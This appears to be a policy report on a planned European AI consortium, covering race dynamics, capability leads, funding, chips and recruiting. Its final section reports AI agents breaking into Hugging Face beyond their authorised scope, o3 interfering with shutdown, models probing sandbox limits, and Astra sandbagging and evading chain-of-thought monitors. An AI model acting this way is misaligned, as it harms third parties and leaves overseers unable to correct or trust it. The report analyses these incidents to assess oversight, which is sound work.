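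*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds similar outcomes in a simpler two-player game. A player that always develops safely earns 59 if the other does the same, but only 5.4 if the other never does. When both players choose between always and never developing safely, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe if the maximum risk of disaster from unsafe development is below about 51%. Above about 92%, both are safe, and in between, either outcome is stable. In the experiment, falling behind drove unsafe development, which is worrying for a consortium because it would start behind.

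### How long leads last

The best available measure of a lead is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

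According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the beginning of July 2026, and the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. Only nine of those changes gave the lead to a different company, according to a table Epoch AI published in September 2026, so leadership was more stable among companies than among models. OpenAI had the top-scoring model for all but 39 days between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. A company can evidently keep the lead for nearly two years, but OpenAI did so by releasing a better model every few months.

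Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that. If a developer with a two-point lead stopped completely and its rivals kept improving at 14 or 15 points a year, they would catch up in about seven weeks.

The developer could also use up its lead more slowly. If safety work slowed its progress by a fifth, it would lose 2.8 points a year relative to its rivals, and a two-point lead would last about 37 weeks. After that it would fall behind unless it found a way to speed up. A lead can therefore make up for a single delay or a temporary slowdown, but not for safety work that slows progress permanently.

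This conversion assumes that rivals improve steadily, but they release models at irregular intervals. The table compares the conversion with what happened after five leading models came out. The lead is how many points the model scored above the best model from any other company, and the last column is how long it took another company to release a higher-scoring model.

| Leading model | Release | Lead in points | Weeks expected at 14 points a year | Weeks until a rival scored higher |
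|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 7.5 | 28 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.1 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 2.0 | 7 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 5.8 | 21 | 7 |

The largest leads disappeared sooner than expected. GPT-5.5 Pro was almost six points ahead, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 less than seven weeks later. When a company releases a model, its rival usually has a stronger one in development, so the gap between released models can greatly exaggerate the real lead. A developer that planned 21 weeks of safety work in April 2026 would have lost its lead before finishing a third of that work.

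Many leads are also too small to measure reliably. Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for its score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Even a two-point lead could easily result from the choice of benchmarks in the index, so a developer that wants to use its lead for safety may not know whether it has one.

Another measure also shows the leading companies close together. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other. By the usual chess rating formula, people would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth company's only about 53% of the time.

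The lead has continued to shift since October 2026. *AI #192*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, reported that Google's newly announced Gemini 4 Carbon was first on a revised index from Artificial Analysis, another company that ranks models. Google had announced its previous model, Argon, only two weeks earlier, and outsiders could not yet use Carbon. In November, according to *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's.

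OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a different measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published this figure for its base models over time. If other developers published it for models still in development, it would be easier to see how far apart the developers were. Models of AI races differ on whether this would make developers more careful.

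### The distance from everyone else

A laboratory may be level with its closest competitor and still be well ahead of most of the world. Its lead over open-weight models is especially important because no developer can withdraw them once they are released. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and 8 points between January and May 2026. The average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

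To calculate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it outscored the leading model in at least 5% of simulations that resampled the benchmark results. That test is generous to open-weight models, but if their central score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. Dividing the 8 points by 14 points a year gives nearly seven months.

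The real gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. But the gap may have narrowed over the summer. The open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July, about five points below the leader.

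This lag gives developers and governments time to prepare for capabilities that will soon be available to everyone. They could use a closed model to find and repair security flaws before criminals can download an equally capable one. Zvi makes a similar argument about unforeseen capabilities, some of which he thinks could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models lacked a large lead. But protection that depends on refusing access to a closed model may last only four to seven months, while a safety method that also works on downloaded models would last longer.

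The gaps between countries are larger. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Europe is further behind. Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April 2026, scored 142.5, about the same as o1 had scored 16 months earlier. A European consortium that started at Mistral's level would have no lead to use on safety for a long time. Under the race model, it would also put little pressure on the leaders until it had nearly caught up.

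### Whether AI research makes leads grow

This could change if AI systems take over AI research. The best model would help its developer build a better one, and a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. In that case, a consortium in the lead could take as much time as it liked for safety work, but it could never catch up if it started out slightly behind.

A simple equation shows what this requires. Suppose each extra point of capability adds b points a year to a developer's rate of progress. Suppose also that a follower closes a share k of the gap each year by copying methods, hiring staff and using cheaper computing. Then

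yearly change in the gap = (b − k) × gap.

The lead grows only if b is larger than k, meaning that AI speeds up the leader's research faster than knowledge spreads. If customers and competitors can use the leader's model as soon as it is ready, they get most of the research benefit too.

Faster research by everyone would make a fixed lead less useful. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, a developer two points ahead would have less than four weeks before its rivals reached its present level. Safety work that depends on human judgement or laboratory trials would not speed up to match.

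There is good evidence that AI does more research work than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff moving from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding software, added code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

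An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, which is when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a developer can benefit from its best model for some weeks before competitors can use it. But the chart measures only spending, and researchers could spend much more on AI without making discoveries much faster.

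The index does not yet show leads growing. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as a straight line, and Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of that line in June 2026. OpenAI's margin over other companies widened from 2.0 points in December 2025 to 5.8 in April, as a compounding lead would, but Anthropic then erased that margin with a single release. The index might still not reveal an acceleration, since nobody knows whether a point at 160 takes as much research as a point at 130.

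In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on the index sped up at about that time. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that scored higher than OpenAI's first two. The discovery sped up everyone's progress but gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months over a company with far less money.

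Past diffusion may be a poor guide if automated research becomes much more powerful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models how AI could accelerate its own development. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, two of the paper's co-authors break this feedback into separate effects and estimate the strength of each. They are least certain how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The acceleration could end if data, computing power or experiments run short, or if AI's research skills do not carry over to other work. The two researchers do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimates are a first draft, and they ask AI companies to release more data.

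Anthropic's models already write code faster than its staff can check it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the main constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster.

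This constraint is also a safeguard for a safety-focused developer, since reviewing the work of AI systems is one of the main ways people keep control of them. A less careful rival could review less and improve its models sooner, and each improvement would then speed up the next. If AI-driven research does make leads grow, time spent on review will put the careful developer further behind.

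## Money, chips and researchers

A consortium that starts behind the leading AI companies needs enough money to catch up, and then more each year to keep pace. Most of the money would buy chips or rent time on them. Much of the rest would pay researchers, who can usually earn more at those companies.

### What the proposals ask for

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wanted at least $15 billion to start the Global Public Benefit AI Lab. In 2024 it expected the cost of training a leading model to rise by 500–1,000% a year, so it warned that the $15 billion would have to grow five to ten times each year unless much more efficient kinds of AI appeared. Taken literally, that means $75–150 billion in the second year and between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion in the third.

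The prospectus names CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor project, as precedents. It puts CERN's annual budget at $1.2 billion and the cost of ITER at $20 billion. The Lab's second year alone would cost at least three times as much as ITER. The four states that the Initiative consulted in Geneva had $130 billion in their sovereign wealth funds, which is less than the upper figure for the Lab's second year.

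The growth rate was probably too high. If costs rose 3.5-fold a year, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, the Lab would have needed about $53 billion in the second year and $184 billion in the third. No international research project has had an annual budget close to that.

The Lab hoped to raise most of its first $15 billion through project finance, in which a project repays investors from its own future income. Governments often pay for dams this way, and a dam can earn money for decades. But competitors usually overtake a leading AI model within months, so lenders would probably insist on firm purchase contracts from the member states, which would leave the states carrying much of the risk anyway. At the time, the Initiative was seeking $50,000 to $300,000 in early investment and preliminary commitments of up to $2 billion.

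*CERN for AI*, a European proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, recommends a smaller sum, €30–35 billion over three years, for competitive computing infrastructure. Its case starts from a count of chips in 2024. The eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint computing programme, had about 32,000 AI chips, most of an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million, 56 times as many, by the end of that year. Because Microsoft's chips were newer, Juijn and colleagues estimate that they would provide roughly 100 times the computing power.

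They also argue that spreading the money across Europe makes the problem worse. Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's next-generation "superchips", each combining two AI chips, while the funding rules of the time limited a single EuroHPC supercomputer to about 5,000.

### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI is much smaller than either plan, but governments back it. According to the Élysée's official release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the seven founding states and the European Commission will create the laboratory by pooling public computing capacity and private investment. The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models that would make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese providers (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

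The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners account for €800 million of this over five years, but Libnanews reports that their contribution combines money, computing time and help from engineers. Nobody has published how much cash the laboratory will receive. It needs cash to pay salaries, and the value of donated computing time depends on the price the donor puts on it.

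It is also unclear who is paying. The Polish newspaper Super Express attributes the whole €800 million to AMD, the American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Libnanews lists the two only as founding partners, alongside others. If they are providing nearly all of the money, losing either would remove a large part of the budget.

AMD's other commitments are much larger. In June 2026, AMD (2026) announced plans to invest up to £2 billion in the United Kingdom over five years, more than twice what all of EFAI's private partners have pledged over the same period. In September, according to Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026), it committed $8.2 billion to the virtual worlds of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. At that month's exchange rate, this was about nine times the private contribution to EFAI.

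The seven states are considering a separate five-year contribution of 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. They would reserve time on public machines instead of building a new data centre. They have not yet said which machines they would use or how much each state would provide.

EFAI will have two legal bodies. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC) to hold their pooled computing capacity. The laboratory will be a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It will hire researchers, choose projects and divide computing time among those projects. An advisory committee will help choose the management, the first research priorities and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network, Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich and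 Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS.

The founders still have to set up both bodies, and each state must complete its national procedures before joining. Other states can join. The founders plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027 and to announce further contributors then.

EFAI closely resembles the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had announced earlier and wanted to make the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world. The Centre for Future Generations expected that initiative to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it will start about 15 months late. Developing a frontier model would by then cost almost five times as much, since costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

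### What 100 million hours can train

An hour on a graphics processor is a poor unit for judging ambition, because readers rarely know how many hours a frontier model needs. It is easier to start with the number of processors that could run without a break for a year:

100,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 11,400 processors

The next step is to convert the hours into operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. In practice a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The yearly total is then

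100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. EFAI would need three and a half years of its five-year computing allotment to do the same, even if it used the hours for nothing else.

On newer chips three times as fast as an H100, the hours would yield 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, still slightly less than were used to train Grok 4. But several EuroHPC machines in 2024 used Nvidia's A100, which is about a third as fast as the H100. On A100s, the hours would yield less than 5 × 10²⁵ operations a year.

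A frontier training run also needs thousands of chips linked so closely that they work as one machine. Libnanews notes that EFAI's allotment will be useful for the most demanding experiments only if the states can group enough processors. Seven countries with 1,600 processors each could support many university teams but could not easily train one very large model.

LUMI-AI, which will be one of Europe's most powerful public machines, is an obvious candidate to supply some of the hours. *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (Lilly, 2026) reports that EuroHPC awarded a €387.8 million contract for it. The machine should be running in Finland in the second half of 2027, too late for the laboratory's first months. AMD is supplying the processors and claims the machine will have up to ten times the AI capacity of its predecessor.

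AMD's chip is better suited to science than to chatbots. Physical simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, and at that precision the chip is up to 8.7 times faster than Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. Running a trained AI model often requires only 4-bit numbers, and at that precision AMD's chip is less than a fifth as fast as Vera Rubin. This may not matter to EFAI, which plans to work on simulation and models of the physical world, but it would be a handicap if EFAI competed directly with chatbot companies.

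### The gigafactories

The European Union's planned AI gigafactories come much closer to the size of company data centres. They are data centres themselves, and would supply computing power to a laboratory without having researchers or a safety mission of their own. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, nevertheless called the idea "akin to a CERN for AI" when she presented it in February 2025, according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*.

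The original plan was for four sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By July 2026, when the formal call for bids opened, the plan had grown to up to seven sites. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, which draws on reporting by Politico, lists four smaller sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three larger ones with 40,000 to 100,000 each. Together they would have between 220,000 and 600,000 chips.

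Early interest was high. According to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*, 76 responses proposed 60 sites in 16 countries. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026. The Commission expects to choose the winners early in 2027 and wants each site to open within 18 months of signing its contract, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*. The first site could therefore open in the second half of 2028.

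The table compares these sites with EFAI's allotment and with Microsoft's reported target for 2024. It counts every chip as an H100 running at 40% of full speed, so it understates what newer chips could do. It also assumes that all the chips work on a single model, which no company or public body would want for long.

| Computing resource | Chips | Operations in a year | Time to train a model the size of Grok 4 |
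|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI's proposed allotment | 11,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 years |
| Gigafactory, smallest size | 25,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 19 months |
| Gigafactory, largest size | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 5 months |
| Microsoft's target for the end of 2024 | 1,800,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 8 days |

A large gigafactory could train a model on par with the frontier models of 2025. But xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 processors in the summer of 2024, so Europe's largest sites would have that many chips about four years after xAI did.

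A consortium would also have to share the gigafactories, which the Commission wants to serve start-ups, established industry, universities and public authorities. Companies will pay for most of the construction and will need customers to recover their money. Agence Europe reports that France has already committed to order €100 million of computing capacity from the site chosen on its soil, for public services including research and hospitals. EFAI's member states could place a similar order for their laboratory, but it would have to be much larger to secure a whole site for months.

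Some of the construction money is uncertain too. The plan calls for up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Public money can cover at most 35% of the total. A smaller site could receive €1 billion in public funding and a larger one €2 billion. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* puts the EU's share at up to €500 million for each of up to four projects, which implies that national governments would provide the other half for the smaller sites. The Commission has allocated €1 billion so far and wants another €4 billion from the EU's next long-term budget, which governments are still negotiating.

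The private share depends on promises that are hard to check. In 2025 the Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including the €150 billion that a group of about 70 companies had pledged. Officials declined several requests from Communications of the ACM to discuss their progress in finding contributors. A spokeswoman for the companies said the investors were ready but gave no details.

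The gigafactory plan also implies a rough price per chip. If €30 billion buys 220,000 to 600,000 chips, each costs €50,000 to €136,000, including buildings and equipment. At those prices, the €30–35 billion that Juijn and colleagues recommend would buy 220,000 to 700,000 chips, well short of Microsoft's 2024 target. EFAI's €1 billion, if it were all cash, would buy 7,000 to 20,000.

### Revenue and grants

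The largest AI companies can afford to spend this much because they sell access to their best models and use the income to buy chips for new ones, which then attract more customers. Investors add money if they expect sales to grow, so a company can build a data centre before its customers have paid for it.

If development costs rise 3.5-fold a year and a company replaces its model annually, it has to earn 3.5 times each model's cost within a year to fund the next one from sales alone. Investors have to cover any shortfall, and they may lose patience. Juijn and colleagues list several start-ups that dropped out in 2024: Microsoft hired 85% of Inflection AI's staff, Amazon effectively absorbed Adept AI, and Google did the same with Character AI.

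A laboratory that depends on grants has no such loop. If EFAI trained an excellent model in its second year, its budget for the third would not automatically increase. EFAI would have to persuade seven governments to contribute more, and public budgets rarely grow 3.5-fold in a year.

EFAI expects to found companies when its research has commercial uses. The earlier Franco-German plan would have handed over successful projects once "private capital can take over", a phrase the Centre for Future Generations quotes with approval. This makes sense as industrial policy, but the laboratory would lose its most profitable work, along with the income from it and some of the people who did it. EFAI could keep shares in the new companies or charge them for licences, although start-ups usually take years to earn a profit.

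The plan for the Global Public Benefit AI Lab was more realistic about this problem than most public proposals. The lab would have sold licences, leased its infrastructure and certified other developers' products, with the aim of becoming financially independent within three to four years. This would have given it revenue to reinvest, but also the same reason to release models quickly that safety-focused companies have.

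European governments may prefer to strengthen companies that already have customers. At the Paris summit where they launched EFAI, 80 companies presented about 30 other projects together worth more than €3 billion, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. The Commission is working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could invest in AI and chip companies. Companies that receive such investment could use their sales to raise more money, so a euro invested in them might achieve more than a euro granted to EFAI. But governments would have less say over how the companies spent it.

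### Dependence on American chips

Even with enough money, the consortium would need companies willing to sell it chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help the gigafactories obtain advanced hardware. Members of the European Parliament and industry representatives have asked whether the sites would prolong Europe's dependence on foreign technology. A senior Commission official admitted to reporters that American suppliers such as Nvidia were "omnipresent", but suggested that others could contribute when the sites are upgraded.

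The American government can restrict exports of advanced chips, as it has done with China since 2022, and could give American companies priority if supplies ran short. Von der Leyen complained at the Paris summit that both the United States and China had limited access to advanced technologies over the previous year. Washington would have more reason to limit the consortium's supply if the consortium was about to overtake American companies, so the risk to that supply grows as the consortium succeeds.

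EFAI could partly rely on the mutual dependency that Guerreschi proposed for the Lab. Two of the states he named, Germany and the Netherlands, are founders, and no chipmaker can produce the most advanced chips in volume without ASML's machines.

This would be difficult to use as a threat, however. If the Netherlands stopped selling the machines, chipmakers could keep producing for some time with the ones they already own. Manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, and Europe would soon feel the shortage too. A laboratory cut off from new chips could also keep using its old ones, but it would quickly fall behind because its competitors add computing power every year. The threat is more credible as protection against a complete cut-off than as a way to get a larger share of scarce chips.

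Europe could instead make its own chips. The European Commission hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage companies to design AI processors in the EU and, "in due course", to manufacture them there. At the Paris summit, BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML committed to large chip design centres, but they want chips for cars, aircraft and robots. A consortium formed in the next few years would have to rely on American designs. The Lab's prospectus also raised the possibility that the Lab would design and make its own chips, which would have meant funding work in one of the world's most expensive industries.

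Chip suppliers may help EFAI because they need customers. AMD has a smaller share of the AI chip market than Nvidia, and it benefits if European researchers learn to write software for its processors. That gives EFAI some bargaining power. Accepting their help could also tie the laboratory to one supplier, since moving large training programs to another company's chips takes time.

### Recruiting researchers

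Europe trains many AI researchers but loses some of them. Juijn and colleagues report that Europe produces 12% of top-tier AI undergraduates and the United States 18%. Of the researchers who attended graduate school in Europe, 71% stay there to work and more than 13% leave for the United States. Juijn and colleagues suspect that Europe loses a higher proportion of the very best, because companies such as Google DeepMind offer leading researchers millions of dollars in stock.

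A non-profit laboratory cannot offer shares that might multiply in value. It can pay high salaries, but EFAI's private contribution averages €160 million a year. Even if all of it came in cash, it would cover only 160 researchers at a total cost of €1 million each, with nothing left for other expenses. Companies also spend heavily on AI for their researchers to use. By late August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was spending $600 a day on it, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, which is more than many European universities pay a professor.

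The Lab promised to pay the global market rate and to attract people with its mission. Its prospectus says that OpenAI recruited from DeepMind by presenting itself as the more ethical project, and that some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic for similar reasons. These examples show that a mission can attract researchers, but also that researchers recruited this way can leave for a mission they prefer. Both OpenAI and Anthropic eventually offered valuable shares as well.

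Security requirements would make hiring harder. The Lab wanted its staff to pass stricter vetting than workers in the most critical nuclear and biological laboratories, and member states to outlaw leaks of what the staff learned. There are good reasons for this if the models are dangerous, but a researcher with several offers may not accept months of vetting and limits on publishing, particularly if moving to another employer later becomes a legal risk.

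EFAI has a better chance of recruiting academics. Universities cannot give them enough computing power for large experiments, while EFAI's allotment would give each of 200 researchers 500,000 processor-hours a year. EFAI also promises scientific freedom and open publication, which matter to people who chose to stay in universities. RAISE, the EU's existing programme for AI in science, is less attractive to them. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes it as a distributed network with €107 million in funding.

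Location and leadership could help too. Juijn and colleagues want a single research site, with the computers in one to five other places, so that talented people can work beside each other without every state demanding its own institute. The Centre for Future Generations recommends a founder with technical credibility and political skill, citing Matt Clifford's role in starting Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example. EFAI has yet to appoint anyone, so its first test will be whether a leading researcher or executive wants the job.

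### Catching up on a small budget

These comparisons may be too pessimistic, because they measure EFAI against the resources the leaders used, and a follower needs fewer. Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance that works out at about 3.2-fold a year. By the time EFAI starts work in spring 2027, a model as good as Grok 4 might need only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. EFAI could train one with less than half of its first year's computing hours.

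DeepSeek, then a follower, reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls. A month later, DeepSeek caught up with the leaders using a reasoning model based on V3. EFAI's yearly allotment would cover about 36 training runs like V3's, so money was clearly not the only thing that separated DeepSeek from its European competitors.

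But the 2.8 million hours exclude earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek also knew from OpenAI's success that reasoning models were worth pursuing. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model, was 100 to 200 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and seemed about as good. Juijn and colleagues argue that OpenAI could build it because the company had first built larger models. A leader has to spend money finding out what works, and followers can use the results without repeating that spending.

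A short calculation shows how far behind a follower with a small budget would be. Suppose that the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year and that matching any given system becomes 3.2 times cheaper each year. A system that led the field a year ago cost 3.5 times less than today's leader to begin with, and has since become 3.2 times cheaper to match. It therefore costs about one-eleventh as much as today's leading system. In general,

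lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(3.5 × 3.2).

A developer with one-eleventh of the leader's budget is a year behind, and one with a fiftieth is about 19 months behind. If the follower's budget stays flat while the leader's keeps growing, the lag increases by about six months every year. To keep the lag constant, the follower has to increase its spending 3.5-fold a year, as the leader does, though it can start from a much smaller sum.

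The calculation assumes that both developers are equally skilled and that the efficient methods become public. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, which would lengthen the lag. A very good team could shorten it, as DeepSeek did. The estimate of falling costs dates from 2023 and may not apply as well to reasoning models.

A consortium that lagged by 19 months would also trail open-weight models, which are only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Its members could download a better model for free. The consortium could save most of the money by starting from one of these models instead of training its own, but it would then depend on companies that may stop releasing their models, and it could not control how anyone else used the original.

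EFAI's resources are much more impressive for safety research that does not need a frontier model. The training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues took roughly 800 processor-hours in total, less than a hundred-thousandth of one year's allotment. EFAI would still have to rent the AI agents that directed the work, but only for about $10,000.

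## What human control requires and what it costs

Developers test four aspects of human control: whether a system stays in scope, accepts correction and shutdown, reasons in a way people can follow, and behaves the same whether or not it appears to be watched. In OpenAI's own tests, its newest models stay in scope better than their predecessors, but they are harder to monitor and show more signs of recognising a test. Control also reduces performance and takes computing power and time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work after test versions of their models had reached outside systems without permission, which gives a rough idea of what developers give up for control.

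### Staying within the authorised scope

A test of scope tells a model which systems it may use, then gives it a difficult task that would be easier if it used others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one that the company built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did.

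A score of zero failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, it might still fail once in every 100 tasks, and a developer's agents carry out far more tasks than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, includes a similar warning, added six days after the release, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

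The British government's AI Security Institute got a less favourable result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests rank the models in opposite order. One reason may be that the institute counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of what it attempts. A developer's own test may also resemble the situations used to train the model. OpenAI amended its card to explain which tests it had built after training.

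OpenAI also ran both models through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which is closer to ordinary use than a test designed to provoke failure. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if people give Astra twice as much work, the number of serious incidents will stay about the same.

Scope also depends on whose instructions a model follows. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from an earlier 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. But attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 1,000 in a row would be 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 12%.

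### Accepting correction and shutdown

The most direct test of shutdown is to tell a model in the middle of a task that it is about to be switched off. When Palisade Research, an American non-profit, did this in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models that Palisade tested complied when given the same instruction. All of these models are now well behind the frontier.

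OpenAI's system card for Astra includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and an automatic reviewer of its actions. These tests show whether a model obeys restrictions while it works, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would let people retrain it or shut it down permanently.

This kind of obedience is harder to achieve on longer tasks. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, the restricted environment in which a model runs. A newer model, built to work towards a goal for a long time, often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Such a model is useful largely because it persists. But a command may fail because of a fault that the user wants the model to work around, or because of a boundary that it should respect, and a model rewarded only for finishing tasks does not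 learn to tell the two apart.

Shutdown also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. That is still much faster than in July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended on the 13th and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until the 20th.

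The procedure also depends on the monitors seeing what agents do. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

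### Reasoning that people can monitor

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they act. People or other AI systems can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. A monitorability test measures how much the text would help them. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about what the model did wrong. OpenAI tests models under ordinary conditions and adversarial ones, in which it gives the model a reason to evade the monitor.

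The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. Astra also had more control over the content of its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation (sandbagging) without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, so the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

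The decline continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which evaded monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi notes that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects this protection to lose its value soon in the cases where it matters. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* gives a similar forecast of about a year.

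Lower monitorability makes the improvement in behaviour harder to confirm. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 80 cases from the older model but only 40 from the newer one. The newer model would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. A fall in flags is therefore good evidence of better behaviour only if the monitor catches the same share of failures as before. OpenAI's other tests do suggest that Astra improved.

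### Behaviour that is the same when unobserved

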